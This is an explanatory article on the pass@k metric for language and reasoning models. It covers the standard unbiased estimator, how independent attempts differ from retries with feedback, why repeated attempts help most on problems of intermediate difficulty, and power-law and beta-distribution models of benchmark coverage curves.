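# Pass@k on easy and hard problems: when repeated attempts help reasoning models and when they do not

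## What does pass@k measure, and how is it computed?

Pass@k is the probability that a language model solves a problem in at least one of k independent attempts. For a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare models, pass@k is the average of those probabilities. Most published figures come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers.

Pass@1 is the ordinary score, with one attempt per problem. Pass@k with a larger k comes closer to measuring whether the model can produce a correct answer at all, and it can be much higher than pass@1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, which solved 28.8% of their test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

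### Attempts, checkers and models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question asked twice will therefore usually get two different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, while higher values flatten the distribution, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often. Two answers to a coding problem may differ only in a variable name, or they may use entirely different algorithms, as Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Pass@k*.

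An attempt, also called a sample, is one complete answer that the model generates without access to its other answers. It ends when the model finishes or reaches the token limit, the maximum length at which the software cuts the answer off. The checker usually marks a cut-off answer wrong. An attempt can be long. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model repair real faults in software projects using tools for searching and editing files. They counted the model's whole exchange with the tools as one attempt and ran up to 250 attempts per fault, each from a fresh start.

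The checker is whatever decides if an attempt is correct. It may be an answer key, a human grader, a set of unit tests (which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones) or a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof. These differ a lot in strictness. An answer key is used to check only the final result, and unit tests cover only the inputs their author thought of.

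A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers make it by further training a base model, and researchers then compare the two. Much of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards attempts whose final answer a checker accepts. In the most common variant, as Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) describe it in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, the model makes a group of attempts at each training question, and training favours those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the question gives no training signal.

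### From one attempt to k attempts

Fix a problem, a model and its settings, and write p for the per-attempt success probability, the chance that a single attempt solves the problem. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The value of p depends on the sampling settings. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. They attributed this to the greater variety of attempts at high temperature. For a given k, pass@k on a single problem depends only on p, so the variety must help by raising p on some problems where it was close to zero, while lowering it on others.

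A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its individual problems. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which average to a pass@1 of 0.358. With ten attempts, the probabilities rise to almost exactly 1, 0.845 and 0.049, which average to a pass@10 of 0.631. Putting the average of 0.358 straight into the formula would give 0.988, which is too high because it treats extra successes on the easy problem as if they could make up for failures on the hard one.

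Coverage is the share of a benchmark's problems that a model solves at least once within a given number of attempts. Its expected value after k attempts is pass@k, and Brown and colleagues treat the two as the same measure. Pass^k, with a caret, is the probability that all k attempts are correct, so it measures reliability. A pass@k curve plots pass@k against k. It never goes down as k increases, but the curves of two models may cross. The crossover is the number of attempts at which the model that led at first falls behind.

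### Where the metric came from

Pass@k comes from program synthesis, the field that tries to generate programs automatically from descriptions. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode into C++ line by line and tested the assembled programs. They reported a "success rate at B", the share of cases in which the system found an acceptable program within B trials. With 100 trials, the success rate rose from about 25% to 44.7%.

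Chen and colleagues credit this work with pass@k, although it does not use the name and its trials were not independent samples. The system tried candidate programs in order of probability, and its better versions used compiler errors to decide what to try next. The Codex paper also counted a problem as solved if any candidate passed, but it used independent samples from one model on one prompt. It also introduced the estimator that is still standard and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Brown and colleagues later extended the same measurement to 10,000 attempts per problem and to mathematics as well as code.

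### The standard estimator

We can only estimate p by running the model and counting successes. The simplest way to measure pass@4 is to make four attempts at each problem and record whether any succeeded. But this gives only a yes or no for each problem, and a second run may well give a different result. Chen and colleagues instead generated more attempts than they needed, 200 per problem for values of k up to 100, and used all of them in the estimate.

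Say that a model has made n attempts at a problem and c of them were correct. Now pick k of the n at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do so, where C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. A selection without a single correct attempt must come entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such selections. The share of selections that contain at least one success is therefore

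1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and this is the estimate of pass@k for that problem. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4 there are 70 possible selections, of which 15 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.786. For a benchmark one repeats this for every problem and takes the average.

It is tempting to skip the counting, take c/n = 0.25 as the value of p and put it into the earlier formula. That gives 1 − 0.75^4 = 0.684. The difference comes from how each method works out the chance that four draws all fail:

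- by counting selections, 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 = 0.214
- by plugging in c/n, 6/8 × 6/8 × 6/8 × 6/8 = 0.316

Plugging in the observed success rate is equivalent to putting each attempt back into the pool after drawing it, so the same failure can be drawn twice, whereas four real attempts would all be separate.

The shortcut is biased even though its estimate here, 0.684, equals the true pass@4 if p is 1/4. Bias concerns the average estimate over all the results that eight attempts can produce when p is 1/4, and two successes is only one of those results.

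| Correct attempts out of 8 | How often, if p = 1/4 | Estimate by counting | Estimate by plugging in c/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.7% | 0.500 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 0.786 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 20.8% | 0.929 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 8.7% | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| 5 or more | 2.7% | 1 | 0.980 or more |
| Average | | 0.684 | 0.607 |

For any p, the counting estimate is correct on average and the shortcut is too low. Any k of the n attempts are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The ratio in the counting estimate is the share of k-attempt selections in which every attempt fails, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, regardless of n. Chen and colleagues reach the same result by summing over the possible values of c.

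The plug-in shortcut becomes more accurate as n grows. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the estimator equals c/n at k = 1 and approaches the shortcut for large n. But Chen and colleagues found that a gap remained even with n more than five times k, so a model could look better just because it had more samples. Sample sizes do vary between models. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that the developers of the code model StarCoder used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models they could reach only through a paid interface.

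An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the table, five successes in eight attempts give a pass@4 estimate of exactly 1, because with only three failures, any four of the eight attempts must include a success. The model could still fail four new attempts in a row. Similarly, a model that fails all eight attempts gets an estimate of 0 but might succeed on a later attempt.

### What has to be true for the estimate to hold

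Estimating pass@k directly requires the number of attempts n to be at least k, so a pass@16 figure based on eight attempts is an extrapolation.

The attempts must also be independent, and n must count attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe software for evaluating coding agents that mistakenly sets n to the number of unit tests in a single submission and c to the number of tests passed. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 score of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000. Both programs are wrong, so each counts as one failed attempt, and pass@5 cannot be computed from one attempt. On simulated agents, the same mistake produced scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while the correct calculation gave scores between 0 and 0.12. The simulation does not measure how many published results contain the error.

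Pass@k also depends on the checker. If the checker accepts wrong answers, c is too high, and every further attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted. Even with a perfect checker, there is a gap between pass@k and what a user would get. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is the score of a system in which an oracle with access to the unit tests picks the best of k samples. A user who asks for code and has no tests for it can't pick the best sample this way.

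### Independent attempts and retries with feedback

Developers often have models learn from a failed attempt instead of starting from scratch. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The model writes a program, and if the program fails, the next prompt contains the problem, the failed program and the error message. The model gets up to five attempts in total.

Such a sequence also ends in success or failure within k tries, but its success rate measures something different from pass@k. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) formalize the distinction in *Seq@K*. In pass@k, the model is given only the problem on every attempt, while in their measure, Seq@K, every attempt after the first also includes all earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt. The chance of success then changes with the contents of the prompt, so there is no single p and 1 − (1 − p)^k no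 longer applies.

Feedback on failed attempts can greatly raise or lower the success rate. On one set of 28 specialist reasoning tasks, Yen and colleagues found that independent sampling solved at most about 14%, while the best model with feedback solved 50% within five attempts. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) found lower success rates with feedback in formal theorem proving. On 11 hard problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B succeeded within 64 attempts 24.5% of the time when the prompt included its failed proofs and Lean's error messages, compared with 75.3% when it started fresh each time. A general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-27B, also did worse with this history in its prompt (44.5% compared with 62.8%), but with so few problems, that difference could be due to chance.

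Copying seems to be part of the problem. In a related experiment, when the prompt included one of DeepSeek-Prover's own failed proofs, 60.8% of its new attempts reproduced that proof. The kind of feedback probably matters too. Yen and colleagues allow feedback from a source that has the correct answer or the grading criteria, whereas a Lean error message only shows what is broken.

The label pass@k is sometimes used for both independent sampling and repeated repair. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Lean proofs of textbook exercises in applied mathematics and reported "Pass@32" as its main result. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 5.78% with one attempt and 19.67% with 32. The solver had up to 32 repair turns for each gap in a proof, and the retry prompts included Lean's errors from failed attempts. One appendix explicitly describes the figure as the chance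 of success within 32 such turns, while another describes the same setting as independent attempts. The 19.67% is a valid measurement of a repair procedure, but it is not comparable to another model's result from 32 independent samples.

*Dr. Boot* (2025) uses a separate name, "edit pass@k", when every incorrect program gets one repair. It compares this score with pass@2k because the model may have written up to 2k programs. This accounts for the extra programs, but the repairs are still not independent attempts.

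Pass@k allows feedback within an attempt. The software-repair runs of Brown and colleagues involved many exchanges with tools, but their results are still pass@k in the strict sense because nothing carried over from one run to the next.

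## Why do repeated attempts help some problems and not others?

Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred on average. A second attempt raises the chance of at least one success only from 1% to just under 2%. After 100 attempts the chance is 63%, and after 500 it is above 99%, so another 500 would barely help. The same pattern holds for any problem the model rarely solves, though the number of attempts needed to reach each stage varies.

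### The curve for one problem

If we plot 1 − (1 − p)^k against k on a logarithmic scale, we get a stretched S. It is flat near 0, climbs around k = 1/p and flattens again just below 1. In the first flat part, the chance of success is roughly k × p, so ten times as many attempts give about ten times the chance, but that chance is still very small. In the last part, more attempts add little because success is already almost certain.

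If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that 1/p attempts all fail is (1 − p)^(1/p). For small p this is close to 1/e, or 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) defines the hardness of a question as the number of attempts that gives this 63% chance, which is −1/ln(1 − p). A 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, because the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, must fall to 1/20, and ln 20 is about 3.

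| p | Attempts for a 63% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 29,956 |

When the chance p of solving a problem on a single attempt is small, raising the chance of at least one success from 5% to 95% takes about 58 times as many attempts. At p = 0.01, the number of attempts rises from about 5 to 299, and at p = 0.001, from about 51 to 2,995. With attempts plotted on a logarithmic scale, a lower p shifts the success curve to the right without changing its shape.

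If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, a standard result that *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) applies to model-written code. However, about 37% of batches of 1/p attempts contain no success. The average is still one success per batch because some batches contain two or three. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares independent sampling with the best result that any coordinated sampler could achieve without changing p. At best, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is k × p, which reaches 100% at k = 1/p.

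### Which problems gain the most

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, making k attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success by 1 − (1 − p)^k − p. This gain is zero when p is 0 or 1, so it peaks in between. In terms of the chance of failure, q = 1 − p, the gain is q − q^k. Its slope, 1 − kq^(k−1), is zero when q = k^(−1/(k−1)), so for large k the gain is largest when p is close to (ln k)/k.

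For k = 10, the formula gives a p of about 0.23, and ten attempts raise the success rate on such a problem from 23% to over 92%. For k = 100, it gives 0.046, and 100 attempts raise the success rate from under 5% to 99%. The peak is broad, so with 100 attempts, any problem with a p between about 0.007 and 0.5 gains at least 50 percentage points.

Orly and colleagues show that after k attempts, one more helps most on problems whose hardness equals k, where the chance p of success on a single attempt is near 1/k. They call this the Goldilocks effect. Much easier problems have probably been solved already, and another attempt at a much harder one will probably fail. The benefit of the extra attempt drops below 37% of its maximum once the hardness is more than about six times k or less than about a third of it. For k = 100, that leaves problems with p between roughly 0.0016 and 0.03. The total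 gain peaks at a higher p because a problem with p = 1/k still has a 37% chance of being unsolved after k attempts.

Both results measure gains in percentage points. Relative gains are largest on the problems a model is least likely to solve. At p = 0.0001, 100 attempts multiply the chance of success almost a hundredfold, but only to about 1%, which is too small to notice on a benchmark curve.

Easy and hard are therefore relative to the model and to k, as *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also notes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) builds this into its definition of "hard@k", the set of problems that a given model fails in all of its first k attempts. A problem with a 10% chance of being solved on each attempt has an 81% chance of being in hard@2 but only a 43% chance of being in hard@8, so whether it counts as hard depends on the number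 of attempts and on luck.

How much repeated attempts help depends on the model as well as the problem. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands, with 32 attempts per task. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once and the much stronger GLM-5.2 succeeded 29 times. If those are the true rates, Qwen would need about 32 attempts for a 63% chance of at least one success, while GLM would have a 99% chance after two. On another task, Qwen failed all 32 times and GLM succeeded 26 times. Both models had estimated their chance of success on that task at 88% beforehand, so a model's own forecast is a poor substitute for running it.

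Across 100 such tasks, Qwen's success rate rose from 42% with one attempt to 85% with 32, and GLM's rose from 72.8% to 92%. Qwen, the weaker model, gained more than twice as many points because more of the tasks were in the range where repeated attempts help it. GLM already solved many of those tasks reliably.

### A benchmark of four problems

A benchmark mixes problems at different stages of the curve. Take four problems with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.001 and 0:

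| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.001 | p = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 0% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40.1% | 1.0% | 0% | 35.3% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 9.5% | 0% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63.2% | 0% | 65.8% |

The average rises at every stage, but a different problem contributes most of the gain each time. Between 1 and 10 attempts, the average rises by 21.5 points, of which 12.5 come from the p = 0.5 problem and almost all the rest from the p = 0.05 problem. From 10 to 100 attempts, the p = 0.05 problem contributes nearly 15 of the 17 points. From 100 to 1,000, almost all of the 13.6-point gain comes from the p = 0.001 problem, which had contributed little until then. The model never solves the fourth problem, so the average cannot exceed 75% with any number of attempts.

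Someone who stopped at ten attempts would see two problems that look equally hopeless, at 1% and 0%. Someone with the averages alone would see a fairly steady climb, although no single problem climbs steadily. (How such steps add up over hundreds of problems is a subject of its own.)

### Long chains of steps

Why would a model that knows how to do something succeed only once in a thousand attempts? One reason is length. If a solution needs m steps and the model gets each right with probability r, independently of the others, then

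p = r^m.

Ten steps at r = 1/2 give p = 1/1,024, and it takes about 709 attempts to reach an even chance of one success. The result is very sensitive to r:

| Chance of getting each step right | p for ten steps | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 709 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 114 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 2 |

Doubling the number of steps squares p. Twenty steps at r = 1/2 would need about 727,000 attempts for an even chance.

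The loss comes from having to get everything right in the same attempt. Suppose a task has two halves, and the model gets each right 10% of the time. Over ten attempts, it has a 42% chance of solving each half at least once, but only a 10% chance of solving both in the same attempt. If a checker could confirm each step and let the model keep the correct ones, the ten-step task at r = 1/2 would take an average of 20 tries at single steps, compared with an average of 1,024 complete attempts when the model starts over each time.

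Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a five-step task in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* If the model's chance of completing each step is r = 0.3, its chance of completing the whole task is p = 0.0024. They say the model then appears incapable of the task even though it can do every step. They expect 128 attempts to yield no successes, which is the most likely result, though there is about a one-in-four chance of at least one. With r = 0.7, p rises to 0.168, and eight attempts have a 77% chance of at least one success.

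Wang and colleagues also tested the model of steps on artificial algebra problems that could not have been in the training data. One system combined moves of a Rubik's Cube, and another combined rotor positions of a simplified Enigma machine. They trained language models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations, using 200 problems at each length. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of operations, as the formula predicts. They also measured the success rate of each step separately, supplying the correct intermediate results, and multiplied these rates together. For the trained models, the product correlated with success on the whole problem at between 0.69 and 0.96. Before training, some of the Llama and Gemma models had so few successes that there was little to correlate.

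In practice, a model may notice a mistake and go back, so r has to mean the chance of getting through a step without leaving an error uncorrected. Steps also differ in difficulty. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies a similar formula to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles, with human solving time in place of the number of steps. The formula is only a starting point, because many of these puzzles depend on finding one mathematical simplification, after which there may be little left to get wrong.

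### Missing ideas and repeated errors

For a puzzle of that kind, it is more useful to think of p as the chance of finding the right idea multiplied by the chance of then carrying it out correctly. If the model finds the idea once in 100 attempts and carries it out correctly 90% of the time, p is 0.009. Perfect execution would raise p only to 0.01. If the model never finds the idea, carrying out the remaining steps more carefully will not help.

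In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the idea from the effect of the code, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They took 75 programming problems that the model solved only sometimes. For each problem, the model wrote five solution sketches in plain language, then 25 programs from each sketch. Success rates for individual sketches tended towards 0% or 100%. Success depended mostly on getting a good sketch, and all 25 programs from a bad one usually failed. They also noticed that asking for a program again often changed only minor details without fixing the flawed idea.

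Misreadings can be just as persistent. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes tests in which researchers varied the numbers in school-level word problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct repeatedly made an unjustified unit conversion when a value for cups of water was 1. GPT-OSS-20B, set to low reasoning effort, repeatedly got a simple multiplication wrong when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Failures that recur with particular numbers on such short problems are hard to explain as random slips in a long chain of reasoning.

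Models often repeat the same error across attempts at a problem. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, drew 24 independent samples per problem from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the programming benchmark MBPP+, 77–78% of the failed programs gave exactly the same wrong test output as an earlier failure on the same problem. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, 47% of wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer. Two programs can produce the same wrong output through different reasoning, so these figures do not measure how often the reasoning was the same. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports many failed questions on which all of a model's wrong answers were identical.

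Long reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more likely to coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which kept everything else about each model the same. The study sampled eight attempts per problem and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without. It was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks.

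Reasoning also reduced the number of failures, so the problems that remained might have been of a different kind. When Althoubi looked only at problems that the model failed at least twice in both modes, the difference remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems to count. Reasoning appears to remove many errors and make the rest more alike.

Attempts can be independent, as pass@k requires, and still repeat the same mistake. They all come from the same model facing the same problem, so if the model nearly always makes a particular mistake, nearly every attempt will contain it. This repetition does not by itself lower pass@k, which depends on p, the probability that a single attempt is correct. A model that is right 20% of the time and gives one identical wrong answer the other 80% still has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. When a problem requires a long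 chain of steps, p is tiny but depends on how reliable the steps are, so modest improvements to each step can raise it a lot. When the model lacks an idea the problem requires, p may be effectively zero even if the model does every routine step perfectly.

### Measured cases: arithmetic in base 7 and base 10

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts on problems whose size they could control. They gave eight reasoning models additions and multiplications in ordinary base 10 and in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. In base 7, 5 + 6 is written 14, so an answer of 11 counts as wrong. The numbers had one to ten digits, which gave 320 combinations of model, base, operation and length. Each combination had 50 problems, with 32 attempts per problem.

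The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, solved 8% of the three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. If every problem had p = 0.08, the formula would predict 93%. A difference of this size is not surprising, because the 8% is based on only four successes in 50 first attempts. The same model never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. Anyone who saw only the first-attempt scores, 8% and 0%, could easily have concluded that the model could do neither task.

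Other models fell in between. On six-digit base-7 multiplication, the 14-billion-parameter version solved 14% of problems on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If every problem had a success probability of 0.14, it would have solved about 99%, so some were probably much harder for it than others, although 50 first attempts are too few to be sure. On four-digit multiplication, the 7-billion-parameter version solved none on the first attempt but 26% within 32. A first-attempt score of zero is compatible with a p of around 1%.

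Gains were large where first-attempt accuracy was between about 5% and 35%. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that, for k = 32, the largest possible gain occurs when p is about 0.11. Gains were smaller at the extremes. All eight models solved every base-10 addition problem within 32 attempts. In 33 of the 80 combinations involving base-7 multiplication, more than half the problems remained unsolved. Going from 16 to 32 attempts reduced the unsolved share by only 3 percentage points on average, but by 32 points in one combination.

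The chain-of-steps model roughly shows how length can lower p, the chance of success per attempt. Within 32 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 94% of three-digit base-7 multiplications but only 26% of four-digit ones. If all problems of the same length were equally hard, p would have been about 0.084 for three digits and 0.009 for four. Multiplying by hand takes 9 single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit numbers. If each product were right with probability 0.76, p would be 0.084 and 0.012, close to the measured drop. Seven-digit numbers need 49 products, so the same reliability would produce one success in about 700,000 attempts. The smallest model's zero scores therefore don't necessarily mean that it lacks the right method.

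This is a rough calculation. It leaves out carrying and adding, and Liu and colleagues did not measure individual steps. Longer numbers were also not always harder, as GPT-OSS-120B had irregular results on short base-7 multiplications. The token limit is another possible cause of the zeros. Attempts were limited to 10,240 tokens. Those at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391, and in the most demanding combinations the average reached the limit. A model that runs out of tokens before it can write an answer will fail every time, even if it has made no mistakes.

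## What shape does a whole benchmark's curve take, and can it be extrapolated?

A benchmark's pass@k curve is the average of its problems' curves. Each problem's curve is S-shaped and rises around k = 1/p, so the benchmark's pass@k is roughly the share of problems with p above 1/k. The shape of the whole curve therefore depends on how p is distributed over the problems.

If a benchmark has as many problems with p between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.001 and 0.01, and the same number in each lower tenfold range, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of percentage points. The curve is then close to a straight line when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic scale. If nearly all problems have p above 0.1, the curve rises quickly and levels off after a few dozen attempts. If half have p near 1 and the rest have p = 0, it stays at about 50%.

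### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Much of what we know about these curves comes from experiments Brown and colleagues ran in 2024. They gave Meta's Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters 10,000 attempts at each problem in four benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (harder competition problems), MiniF2F-MATH (MATH problems restated in Lean) and CodeContests (competitive programming). They also ran several smaller or older models on MATH and CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite, a software-repair benchmark, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 attempts to limit the cost. None of these models was a reasoning model in today's sense.

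| Benchmark | Model | Coverage with fewer attempts | Coverage with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.8% (100) | 95.3% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |

The best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a much weaker model beat it through repeated attempts alone. The 57% for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, probably includes some lucky guesses at the final answer. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

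Most of the curves roughly followed a simple formula. With c for coverage,

log c ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a is a negative number and b a positive one, both fitted to the data. When c is close to 1, −log c is almost the same as 1 − c, the share of problems still unsolved. At that end of the curve, the formula therefore amounts to a power law: every tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by the same factor, 10^b. The fit was visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH.

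Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on the logarithmic axis. This would happen if a weaker model's p were lower than a stronger model's by about the same factor on every hard problem.

If we fit the formula to the SWE-bench Lite results for 1 and 250 attempts, b is about 0.21 and the extrapolated result for 10,000 attempts is 76%. To judge whether that extrapolation is reliable, we need to know why the formula fits.

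### Why the average follows a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that the fit is odd. The chance that a single problem is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, far faster than any power law. They found that when the Pythia models attempted 128 MATH problems, each problem's failure rate did fall exponentially, but the average over the same problems followed a power law.

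Their explanation is that, as k grows, the average depends on a shrinking group of very hard problems, those with p below about 1/k. How fast the average falls depends on how the problems' values of p are distributed near zero.

The exponent takes only a few lines to derive. Let f(p) be the density of p over the problems. The unsolved share after k attempts is

1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

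For large k, only small values of p contribute, and there (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C × p^(b−1) for some constants C and b. Now substitute u = kp, so that p = u/k and dp = du/k:

1 − pass@k ≈ C ∫ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp = C × k^(−b) ∫ e^(−u) u^(b−1) du.

The last integral does not contain k. It is a constant, the gamma function Γ(b), so the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−b).

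If the density is flat near zero, b is 1 and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. If b is 0.35, the density rises steeply towards zero, and ten times as many attempts leave 45% as many unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies a density of this form.

On a benchmark with few very hard problems, the unsolved share can fall faster than any power law. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) show this in *Don't Let Gains FADE* by adapting the proof to a density that vanishes quickly enough near zero. Any real benchmark also has a finite number of problems, so the power law has to end once k is well past 1/p for the hardest problem the model can solve.

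### A simple model with a ceiling

Levi (2025), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, turned this idea into a formula for the whole curve. In Levi's model, a fraction A of the problems is within the language model's capacity, and it always fails the others. For the solvable problems, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. The density is proportional to p^(b−1) × (1 − p)^(a−1), so b controls how many problems are very hard and a how many are very easy. Averaging over this distribution gives

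pass@k = A × [1 − a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (a+k−1)/(a+b+k−1)].

Each fraction in the product is the chance that the next attempt at a solvable problem fails, given that every earlier attempt failed. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is b/(a+b+n), or roughly b/n for large n. For large k, the product shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), and the curve levels off at A.

Levi fitted the model to Brown and colleagues' MATH data for Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-2.8B, and found values of b between 0.32 and 0.38. For Llama-3-8B, the fit has a = 2.4, b = 0.34 and no ceiling below 100%. The table compares the unsolved share under this fit with the share if every problem had p = 0.124, the fit's average.

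| Attempts | Unsolved, fitted spread of p | Unsolved, p = 0.124 for every problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 55% | 27% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 | 12% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 5.6% | practically 0 |

In the fitted model, a problem still unsolved after 100 attempts has only a 0.33% chance of being solved on the next one. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) use this slowdown to measure b in *More Bang for the Buck*. They give every unsolved problem one attempt per round and record how many are solved and how many remain. If p follows a beta distribution, the number remaining divided by the number solved in the next round rises linearly with the number of rounds, with slope 1/b. For Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, this gave b = 0.34, the same value they got from the pass@k curve.

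When b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite in this model, because the average of 1/p diverges. Someone who works on each problem until it is solved will eventually get stuck on one and spend the rest of the budget there. Meir and colleagues compared this policy with cycling through the unsolved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, using Brown and colleagues' published attempts, cycling reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

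A and b depend on both the model and the benchmark, so further training can change their values. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies this in a linear model simple enough to solve exactly. Training that model reduces the number of very hard cases, which changes how pass@k grows with k.

A formula can fit a curve well and still be wrong about where it ends. Levi also tried a second formula, in which successive attempts become less and less independent, and it fit the same three curves about as well as the beta distribution. The fitted ceilings were between 93% and 100% with the beta distribution and between 80% and 95% with the second formula.

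### What a small number of attempts leaves open

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of 100 benchmark problems. It solves 80 easily and fails all 320 attempts at the other 20. If p is 0 for those 20, pass@1000 is 80%. If p is 0.002 for each, pass@1000 is 97%. But at p = 0.002, the chance that all 320 attempts fail is 53%, so the model could easily have produced the same results in either case.

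When we forecast the results of k attempts from a smaller number n, most of the error comes from problems with p between about 1/k and 1/n. Few of them are solved in n attempts, but most would be solved in k. Problems with p exactly zero have the opposite effect and put a ceiling on the curve. This ceiling need not reflect the model's ability. In Brown and colleagues' data, the only GSM8K problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed in all 10,000 attempts had an incorrect answer key.

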